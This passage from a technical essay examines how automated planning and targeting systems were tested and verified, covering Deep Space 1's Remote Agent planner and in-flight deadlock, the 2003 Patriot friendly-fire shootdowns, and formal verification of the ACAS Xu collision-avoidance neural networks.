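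The 88% is a share of the bugs eventually found, and nobody knows how many remained. Smith and his colleagues wrote that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability". Even if 289 tests drawn at random from real use had all passed, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1%, by the 3/n rule. The team had instead chosen its tests to cover combinations.

The planner showed no fault in flight, but it made only a few plans. The first one worried the team because the planner was backtracking far more than it had in a ground test the day before. Engineers later found that the spacecraft and the testbed held different versions of a file listing asteroids to photograph. The planner had solved a slightly different problem from the one in the rehearsal, and its plan was correct. Bernard and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, which is fair, although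 it is evidence from only one plan. But the final rehearsal had used the wrong input, and the team learned this only after the flight had begun.

### A new mission profile two months before flight

The team mostly tested variations of the goals it expected to use. For most of the project, these goals came from a planned 12-hour trial and six-day main experiment. In March 1999, the managers of Deep Space 1 asked the team to leave the camera on because they were concerned about thermal effects. They also asked it to run the engine for only about 12 hours, to keep the probe on course for an asteroid in July. The team compressed the six-day experiment into two days and removed five goals.

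The two-day schedule was harder to plan than the six-day one. The six-day schedule had spare time between activities, so the planner could usually fit each one in without revising earlier choices. In the two-day schedule, the planner had to backtrack and sometimes ran out of time.

Smith and his co-authors contradict themselves, writing first that the new profile exposed no new bugs and later that it caused new failures to find a plan. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, supports the second statement. It reports 22 requests for changes to the planner in early 1999, all for problems found outside formal testing. In the vast majority of cases, the planner was working correctly but could not find a plan in time. The paper attributes these problems partly to the shorter schedule and partly to the wrong assumption about turns and the gaps in the test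 generator.

It was too late to build a new test suite for the whole profile, so the team arranged the two-day experiment so that the known harmful combinations could not occur. The team then tested the variable that worried it most, which was when a failure might force the executive to request a new plan. A new plan could start at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. Engineers who knew the domain model identified 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change, then ran 88 tests at, near and between them.

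The 88 tests revealed two more bugs. They also indicated that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5% of starting times, or some 14 minutes in two days, so the team prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if a request came at one of those times. The engineers could make such a precise estimate because they knew at which starting times the planner's behaviour should change, though the estimate would be wrong if they had missed one. With 88 random tests, the failure rate could have been as high as 3.4% even if every test had passed.

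A military staff could not rely on the same solution. Its goals and forces change daily, partly because of the enemy, and it cannot prevent combinations that its planner handles badly from arising. It could keep those kinds of problems away from the planner, but only if testing had identified them.

### Ways to measure a planner's coverage

The team knew informally that it had tested variations of a few baseline goals well and everything else hardly at all. A formal coverage measure would divide the possible inputs into groups that the planner should handle similarly, then count how many groups the tests had reached. Smith and his colleagues proposed three ways to do this using the domain model.

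Constraint coverage counts how many of the model's rules the tests have used, and in what forms. In the earlier example of a radar and a bridge, the two-aircraft plan never uses the rule for rearming, so testers would miss an error in that rule however often they repeated the test. A test with one aircraft would use that rule.

Goal-interaction coverage means testing goals that compete for the same resource. If two kinds of activity both use power, the tests should include one case with too many of the first kind, one with too many of the second, and one in which the two kinds exceed the supply together but not separately. The same method would suit strike missions and reconnaissance flights that need the same tankers.

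A third measure uses the slack in a plan, the spare time between its activities, to choose starting times for new tests. The 88 late tests were a manual version of this. In 2000, Smith was developing the goal-interaction measure and Muscettola was developing the slack measure. Bernard and colleagues also reported that NASA's Ames Research Center was working on tools that would simulate every behaviour a planning model was meant to allow, while its developers were still writing it.

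A coverage measure would also save work after a change. If testers knew which rules each test exercised, they could repeat only the tests that involved the altered rules, and before approving a proposed fix, a manager could estimate how much testing it would need.

Smith and his colleagues calculated that 140 parameters could describe almost any set of goals with up to three of each type. All-pairs testing would then need 175 cases with three values for each parameter, or 337 with five. The main obstacle to broader coverage, more than the number of tests, was that many of those cases would contain impossible goals. An analyst would have to work out whether a missing plan meant a bug or a problem with no solution. Smith's team suggested filtering out the obvious impossibilities with simple checks.

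Better coverage may not reveal more bugs. The paper proposed testing this by planting known faults in a planner and counting how many each method found. Coverage measures would also miss anything left out of the domain model, such as the second radar in the earlier example.

### Searching the executive for timing errors

The executive ran several tasks at once, and its behaviour depended on the order in which the computer interleaved their steps. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A tester does not control the order, so repeating a test many times may exercise only a few of them.

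A model checker can try them all, because it searches every reachable state of a simplified model for a violation of a stated property. In *Verification and validation of AI systems that control deep-space spacecraft*, Lowry, Havelund and Penix (1997) described plans to use model checking on the executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues did so in April and May 1997 with a model checker called SPIN, and report the results in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

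They examined the part of the executive that stopped tasks from interfering with each other. If a task needed the camera on, it recorded a lock on that condition so that no other task would switch the camera off. A monitoring task compared the locks with a database of the spacecraft's current state and intervened if, for example, the camera had failed while a task still depended on it.

The researchers stated two properties. A task must release all its locks before it ends. If a locked condition stops holding, every task that relies on it must end, either by itself or because the monitor stops it. They then rewrote about 3,000 lines of the executive's code as a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions.

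SPIN searched between 3,000 and 200,000 states for each version of the model, which took 0.5 to 20 seconds. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one more. The search revealed five errors. One let a task end without releasing a lock, three broke the rule about lost conditions, and the fifth only made the program repeat some work. The executive's programmers said testing would probably not have found the errors.

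One of the errors was a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. The monitor slept when it had nothing to do and woke when it received a signal that the locks or the database had changed. A counter recorded each change, so that the monitor could notice any that occurred while it was awake. The failure happened in four steps:

1. The monitor compares the locks with the database and finds no problem.
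2. It checks the counter, finds no new change and decides to wait for a signal.
3. Before it begins to wait, a condition on the spacecraft changes. The counter goes up and a signal goes out, but no task is waiting to receive it.
4. The monitor begins to wait. It has already checked the counter and does not look again, so it sleeps while the problem remains.

The program fails only if the signal arrives in the very short gap between the second and fourth steps. Havelund and his colleagues recommended placing the check and the start of the wait in a critical section, which is code that the computer must finish before it runs another task. The signal could then arrive only before the check, which would detect it from the counter, or after the wait had begun, when it would wake the monitor.

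### What the simplified model could hide

SPIN's search was exhaustive only for the model. Havelund and his colleagues had used their judgement to decide which details to remove, and had not proved that the model kept every error in the original program. SPIN would have missed any error that needed more tasks than the model contained, any error in the code they left out, and any violation of a property other than the two they had stated. Every error it found was also in the real code, so the simplification had not caused false alarms.

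Even a small simplification can change a program's behaviour. In a later model of the executive, the researchers made the event counter cycle through 0, 1 and 2, because a counter that grows forever has infinitely many states. If exactly three events occur between two checks, this counter returns to its old value, so the task detects no change and waits. In the real program, the counter would be three higher and the task would carry on.

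They later built a tool that replaced such counters with simple facts, such as whether two counters were equal, and used automated proof to make sure the simplified program still allowed everything the original could do. This removed one source of human error, but the user still had to choose which facts to keep, and a poor choice could make the simplified program too crude to be useful.

Modelling a whole military planning system this way would be a huge task, since modelling 3,000 lines of code took 12 person-weeks. The method is more practical for small parts in which several programs share data, such as the software that updates a target database while a planner reads it.

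### The executive stops in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. on 17 May 1999. It made a plan, photographed asteroids, replanned after a simulated camera fault, and started the engine. Around seven the next morning, controllers noticed that it had not sent the scheduled command to stop the engine. Its executive had stopped carrying out the plan, though the rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft were healthy.

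The cause was the same kind of race condition that SPIN had found two years earlier in a different part of the executive. Two tasks signalled to each other in turn. The signal from the second task arrived after the first had checked its counter but just before it began to wait. The first task missed the signal and kept waiting, while the second waited for a reply. Neither could continue, which is known as a deadlock.

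More than 300 hours of system testing had never produced this failure. McHale, a trade-press journalist, quotes Muscettola as saying that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. By the 3/n rule, the chance of failure would then be below about 1 in 1,000 per run, provided that conditions in flight were the same. A difference in conditions seems a more likely explanation than bad luck for the failure on the first run in space. The order in which tasks run depends on the operating system and on whatever else the computer is doing, and Havelund and his co-authors say that the testers had not anticipated the circumstances in which the failure occurred.

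The 1997 study did not prevent the failure, partly because the researchers had set out to evaluate model checking rather than to approve Remote Agent for flight, so they did not have the task or the resources to examine the whole executive. Programmers also wrote the faulty code after the study had ended. The study could have led to a search for the same pattern in all later code, but evidently nobody searched, or the search missed this instance.

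The model-checking group then tried to find the error without being told where it was. On the Friday after the failure, some members began reading the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The next day they gave these to colleagues, who built a small model in Java. By Sunday a model checker had found the deadlock. The group knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and members recognised the pattern from 1997, so the test was not entirely blind. It is therefore better evidence that model checking can confirm a suspicion quickly than that it would have found the error unaided.

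Bernard and colleagues drew a related lesson from the team's choice of tests. Most were designed to exercise the domain models, and the team had assumed that these would also test the programs using the models well enough. Bernard and colleagues recommended formal methods for the programs, because these stay largely the same from one mission to the next and several missions can share the cost. This would also suit an armed force that used one planning program with a different domain model for each theatre.

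### The shutdown command and the unsent patch

The failure did no lasting harm, partly because the designers had assumed that Remote Agent might fail. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault-protection software, could disable it. All its messages to the rest of the spacecraft passed through a small program in the ordinary flight software. When it received the command, this program cut off Remote Agent's communication and then ended its process, so the shutdown did not depend on Remote Agent working properly.

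The ordinary fault protection also kept running. The designers set Remote Agent to respond to problems slightly before the fault protection would. If Remote Agent did not solve a problem quickly enough, the fault protection would shut it down and take over.

Remote Agent could still cause harm before anyone stopped it, by using too much memory, processor time or communication capacity, or by sending a bad command. The team tested the effects of overuse with a script that used up those resources. To catch bad commands, engineers reviewed those sent in normal test runs, and a program checked them against the flight rules.

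When the executive stopped on Tuesday morning, controllers sent it simple commands to find out what had happened, then ended the run. They had time to investigate because the spacecraft was in no danger. A military staff can switch off a planner just as easily, but aircraft may already be flying to a target and waiting for new orders. Shutting down the planner then helps only if people or another program can take over the planning at once.

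By late Tuesday afternoon, the Remote Agent team had found the missing critical section and written a patch. The managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it because they thought the team had not tested it enough and that the error was very unlikely to recur in the six-hour run planned for Friday. The team also had a procedure for meeting most of its objectives if the error did recur.

The team had made similar decisions before the flight. From January 1999, a board of senior members had to approve every change to the code. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Nayak and his co-authors explain that each fix produced a program that nobody had fully tested, and there was less and less time to repeat the tests. The board often preferred to keep a known bug and avoid the situations that would trigger it. This was reasonable when the operators controlled those situations,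 but an enemy who learned of the bug would try to create them.

The unpatched program ran again on Friday 21 May, and the deadlock did not recur. However, a message about the state of the engine was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, leaving Remote Agent with a wrong record of what the engine was doing. Sending such messages repeatedly would have avoided this, but the team had considered it unnecessary for a short experiment. The wrong record did no harm, and Remote Agent met the rest of its objectives. Nobody had found the cause of the lost message when Bernard and colleagues published their report the following year.

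## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, makes narrower decisions than a planning system. It tracks objects in the sky, classifies each one, and either helps its crew decide whether to fire or fires by itself. The Army had tested Patriot, fielded it in 1984 and used it in the 1991 Gulf War, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The official inquiries show how a complex automated system failed in combat, and they traced some of the causes to planning.

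A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought Safeguard's logic unsuitable for the lower, more crowded airspace that Patriot covers. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control every step of an engagement.

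### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Patriot system sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should answer with a code, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

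The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which listed eight contributory factors. Patriot's classification rules were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board thought the rules should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. Patriot also used a missing IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the lack of a reply from the Tornado gave the crew no independent check on the classification.

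The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too.

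The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of friendly flights. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

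US Central Command, which ran the war, placed more of the blame on the aircraft. Its officials said the Tornado's failed transponder had led Patriot to misidentify it, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British account is more convincing, because the transponder failure was fatal only in combination with the broad rules, the missing links and the instruction to fire early.

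On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, said that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one. A Central Command spokesman quoted in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* said that investigators were looking for changes in procedure, but he did not explain why the battery had locked on. Some other pilots made frantic calls to radar control aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock, according to the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*.

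Lieutenant Nathan White also worried about Patriots, and in his last email home he named avoiding them as one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003). On 2 April he was flying an F/A-18 back to his carrier when a battery near Karbala reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery detected the same supposed missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Central Command found that these reports made all three crews "increasingly confident" (*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, Washington Post, 2004). The command centre then ordered two missiles launched, and they killed White.

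Hawley describes the last step differently. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before the system fired. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready.

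The two accounts may describe the same order. Hawley calls it tantamount to an order to engage, and Central Command's investigators may have recorded it that way. The investigators also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, as NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports, but their public summary gave no details. Hawley's account is more useful to a tester because it identifies the settings that combined to cause the launch.

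### Forty-one thousand flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The same crews worked among some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

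The task force often lacked the data to be sure of exact causes, but it criticised three parts of the system. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as in many earlier training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot, Navy ships and radar aircraft did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly. The task force recommended repairing Mode 4, setting safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control.

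A system can be wrong very rarely and still be dangerous. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of one in 20,500, but Patriot crews engaged few targets of any kind. By Hawley's count, two of their eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

The scale of the war and the rarity of the shootdowns help to explain why test ranges had not shown the problem. A flight test involves a few interceptors and targets, while the coalition had about 60 batteries in the field and flew nearly 1,400 sorties a day. Even a battalion-level test needs simulators connected to real Patriot equipment, because no range can supply enough targets and friendly aircraft. If testers had assembled the whole force for a day, and shootdowns had occurred at the wartime rate, they would have had about a 6% chance of seeing one. Even in a week, they would probably have seen none. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below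 one in 20,500 would have taken about 61,500 flights without a shootdown.

Simulators can produce that many flights cheaply, but they include a dead transponder, missing codes or radar interference only if someone thinks to add them. Test teams also usually have their communications equipment, which the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked. More test flights without these problems might have revealed very little.

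### Perrow and Scharre on unavoidable accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with two properties will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that their parts interact in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one step follows another with little spare time or room for improvisation, so a small failure spreads before anyone understands it. His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several minor faults combined and misled the operators. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. He added that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one brings new interactions.

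Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies this to weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own. He accepts that such a weapon might work well under most conditions, but asks what happens when it fails. People control an autonomous system by predicting what it will do and correcting it when it goes wrong. Complexity makes prediction harder because testers cannot try every interaction within the system and with its surroundings. The damage from a failure depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the system runs before someone corrects it. If a faulty weapon fires once a minute and its operator needs ten minutes to notice and stop it, it may fire ten times. If the weapon needs approval before each shot, the operator has a chance to stop it every time. Scharre worries most about a fault shared by many copies of a weapon, which could all attack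 friendly forces at once.

The Patriot record supports part of this argument. People did limit the damage. Commanders changed the procedure after the Tornado was shot down, and no battery kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. But human approval did not save the Tornado, because the Patriot crew decided to fire using a classification they could not check in the minute available. Human approval can act as a fail-safe only if the person has independent information and enough time to use it.

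### The reply from high-reliability research

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, studied organisations that run hazardous, complex systems with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They credited this record to habits an organisation can learn. Members report small errors and near misses, train constantly, check one another's work, and let the person who knows most make the decision in an emergency, whatever their rank. On this view, a serious accident usually means the organisation ignored warnings, and better habits could have prevented it.

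The causes of the two shootdowns give some support to each side.

| Cause | Type | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Mode 4 identification | Known defect | Training exercises had revealed it |
| Too much trust in automatic mode | Known risk | Hawley had warned Army developers in 1992 |
| Missing communications equipment | Known shortage | The equipment was still in transit |
| Overly broad classification rules | Design error | A review against Iraq's weapons could have found it |
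| Transponder failure without a cockpit warning | Hidden fault | The check before engine start had found nothing wrong |
| Several crews confirming one false track | Interaction | Each crew took the others' reports as support |
| A "ready" order that caused a launch | Interaction | It depended on standby launchers and automatic mode |

The loss of the Tornado mostly fits the high-reliability view. The aircraft's particular fault was hidden, but commanders should have known from years of poor Mode 4 performance that an aircraft that did not respond might be friendly. Hawley says that developers and trainers rejected his warnings, and that anecdotal reports of near misses in 1991 led to no change. His account partly defends his own advice, but the task force's remarks about Mode 4 independently show that the Army and its partners had not acted on a known problem.

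The loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow better. The standby rule was a sensible safety measure, but within eleven days it had combined with automatic mode and an ambiguous order to cause a second shootdown. The extra reports also made matters worse, because they looked like independent confirmation. The command centre was relying on what the two batteries told it, so agreement among the three was weak evidence that they were right, as it was with the separately written programs that failed on the same inputs.

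Even so, this interaction was simple enough to find in advance. A launcher is ready or on standby, the battery is in automatic mode or not, and a track looks hostile or not, which gives eight combinations. Listing them would have shown that the system fires when a launcher becomes ready while the battery is in automatic mode and a track looks hostile. It would have been harder to realise that an officer might order a launcher to be made ready without intending it to fire. Perrow's theory explains why new combinations keep appearing, but it does not show that this one was impossible to catch.

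The high-reliability view also has a weakness when applied to war. Air traffic controllers and carrier crews practise their real task every day, so they see many small errors and can learn from them. An air defence crew may wait months for a real target. After the shootdowns, an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Exercises can provide some of the missing practice, but only if they include friendly aircraft that look hostile.

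*Normal Accidents* and the high-reliability studies both concentrate on how people run a system. *Machine Failing* (2024), which includes the Patriot shootdowns among its four cases, examines an earlier stage, when armed forces buy the software. It argues that they often leave development to contractors and limit users' input. Safeguard's influence on Patriot is a good example, since the 2003 crews had to manage a choice that engineers had made decades earlier for a different kind of war.

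Similar faults appeared again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, part of an aircraft carrier's strike group, fired on American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and shot one down. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship's data link had repeatedly dropped out, its IFF displays had failed in several ways, and the sailors on watch did not clearly understand which functions were working. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the strike group first saw signs of serious trouble when its lawyer noticed friendly tracks where others had identified an anti-ship missile. The case does not refute the high-reliability researchers, who had studied how carriers launch and land aircraft, but it suggests that good habits on the flight deck may not extend to the links between ships and aircraft.

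### From air defence to planning tools

In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) at the US Naval Postgraduate School studied software closer to a planner, which would help officers identify threats, predict how engagements would turn out and choose a response. They divided an air defence engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the result, and looked for possible failures at each stage. They then worked through scenarios of ballistic missile defence, ship self-defence and wider-area defence. They drew the hazards from published research and their own experience, so the study is useful for deciding what to test but not for estimating how often the software would fail.

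Several of those hazards apply to planning tools. An aid may learn from old or faulty data, or choose badly when another automated aid disagrees with it. The second problem could arise if an air staff used one program to plan strikes and another to assign air defences. Testing each program alone would not show what happens when their outputs conflict. The Patriot crews trusted their aid too much, but the team also considered officers who trust an aid too little. A test should therefore include both correct and incorrect advice and record how often officers accept each.

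The Tornado's route is the detail most relevant to planning. The British board found that the aircraft might have taken a different route home if the people who wrote the return procedures had considered the Patriot batteries' locations and range. An automated planner would make the same mistake if its domain model included enemy air defences but left out friendly ones, and a plan validator using that model would approve the route.

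The model would also need to allow for equipment that fails unnoticed. If one transponder in a thousand stopped working without warning, about 1.4 aircraft a day would return without a working one at the pace of flying in 2003. A plan that was safe only if every transponder worked would therefore rest on a false assumption almost daily. Testers could give the planner such cases and check whether its routes kept these aircraft away from batteries that might fire on them.

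Planning tools have an advantage over Patriot, because officers can usually review a plan before anyone acts on it, as in the US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025. Cruz and colleagues, however, start from the goal of deciding faster than the enemy. If a staff uses all the time its planning tool saves to issue orders sooner, it loses the time in which someone could notice a friendly battery under an aircraft's route home.

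## Proving properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has to choose a manoeuvre at least as quickly as a Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire. But its choice depends on so few numbers that researchers have proved some properties of the system for every input in a given range, which testing cannot do. ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which is intended to replace the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a civilian regulator, has led the family's development.

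### A policy worked out before take-off

The designers of ACAS X ran the planner's search in advance, and the aircraft carries the resulting policy. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next situation for each possible action. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) explain in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that a program then chose the instructions, or advisories, that minimised the chance of a near mid-air collision. With lower priority, it also minimised the number of advisories, because they disrupt the flight.

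The program used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment two aircraft would meet. Just before that moment, the risk of each advisory follows directly from the aircraft's positions. One second earlier, the program rates each advisory by the situations it may lead to, which it has already rated. Repeating this step fills a table of scores for the whole encounter. The program has therefore compared sequences of actions, as a planner does, even though the table gives only one action at a time.

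The ACAS Xu table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Its five possible outputs are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Katz, Barrett and colleagues report in *Reluplex* (2017) that the table needed over two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Together the networks need less than three megabytes.

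Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units and five outputs. Each output is the score for one advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The networks are unusually well suited to proof because five numbers within known limits describe every situation a network can encounter. Engineers also agree on the definition of a failure, which is two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. The strike planner with 20 aircraft and 30 targets had 50 yes-or-no inputs even without fuel or weather, and its failures are much harder to define.

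### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Researchers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a neural network also produces an output for the infinitely many inputs between those tested. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, checks properties over the whole range of inputs.

The user writes a property as limits on a network's inputs and outputs. For example, to check that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead, the user limits the inputs to those that describe such an intruder and the outputs to the forbidden result, in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Reluplex then searches for an input that meets all the limits. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

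Most of a network consists of weighted sums, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, handles efficiently. The last step in each hidden unit is harder to handle. This step, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A solver can split the problem into these two cases, each of which is linear, but splitting on all 300 units could produce 2^300 problems, or about 2 × 10^90.

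Reluplex avoids most splits by temporarily letting values break the ReLU rule and then repairing them. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, x, and two hidden units. One unit receives p = x and outputs a = max(0, p). The other receives q = −x and outputs b = max(0, q). The network's output is y = a + b. To find out whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1, Reluplex starts with every value at zero and makes repairs one at a time.

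| Repair | x | p | a | q | b | y | Rule still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y must be at least 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y = a + b |
| Raise a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a = max(0, p) |
| Raise p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p = x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q = −x |
| Lower q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

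The answer is x = 0.5, and Reluplex found it without a split.

Proving that something cannot happen may require a case split. Suppose x can lie between −1 and 1, and the property is that y never exceeds 1. Then p and q lie between −1 and 1, and a and b lie between 0 and 1. These limits alone would allow y to reach 2, so the solver splits on the first unit. If p is zero or more, then q is zero or less, b is zero, and y equals x, which is at most 1. If p is negative, then a is zero and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds.

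Splitting on the first unit also settled the second, so one split was enough. Similarly, in the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled the rest. Reluplex split on a unit only after repairing it five times, and it kept recalculating the limits on the others.

No such shortcut is reliable for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so, as with planning, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof builds logical "and", "or" and "not" out of ReLUs, so that a hard logic puzzle can be rewritten as a question about a network.

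### The properties that held and failed

The researchers tried to prove ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. The times below are totals for the checks that finished.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well if the intruder is distant and much slower | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst choice in similar conditions | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
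| No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead (two versions) | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if vertical separation is large | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Three other checks on single networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

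Of 171 checks, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. Thirty-five of the refutations were of a single property, which turned out to be faulty. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn when the intruder is already far away, and the researchers later judged this acceptable. The other refutation exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, which simulations had already shown. The developers planned to retrain the network.

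Katz and colleagues also tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simpler problems, with a limit of four hours. The best of them solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

Proof time depends heavily on the range of inputs that a property covers. For one situation, Katz and colleagues proved in six seconds that changing any input by up to 0.01 would not alter the advisory. Extending the proof to changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours. Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, so these results fall slightly short of proof. The researchers monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

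### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Newer tools overtook Reluplex long ago. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026, uses graphics processors to carry the input limits forward through every layer. It splits the problem only where the resulting output limits are too loose to decide the question, as they were in the hand-worked example.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of test problems. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) each, are now among the smaller entries. The largest, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Its inclusion means that verification tools can attempt some questions about a network of this size, such as whether changing a single pixel can change the classification,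 but not that they can answer most of them.

The competition's time limits give a rough idea of how much faster verification has become. All the problems in one set must fit into six hours, so the problems in a set of 100 get an average of 3.6 minutes each. Reluplex needed ten days for the completed checks in the table above, though on different hardware.

Some kinds of network remain hard to verify even at a modest size. One benchmark uses transformers, the design behind today's language models. Its proposers cut the networks to two or three layers, and these classified only about 60% of images correctly. A military staff that planned with a language model would be using a far larger transformer.

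Rounding also still causes trouble. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers used to accept counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require the inputs to meet the limits exactly, but borderline results may still depend on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

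### Fifteen billion counterexamples in the airliner table

Reluplex checked a network's outputs but did not account for the aircraft's movement. Jeannin and colleagues had already done so in their 2015 study of ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, which issues instructions to pilots to climb or descend. The FAA funded the study, and the researchers worked closely with the system's developers.

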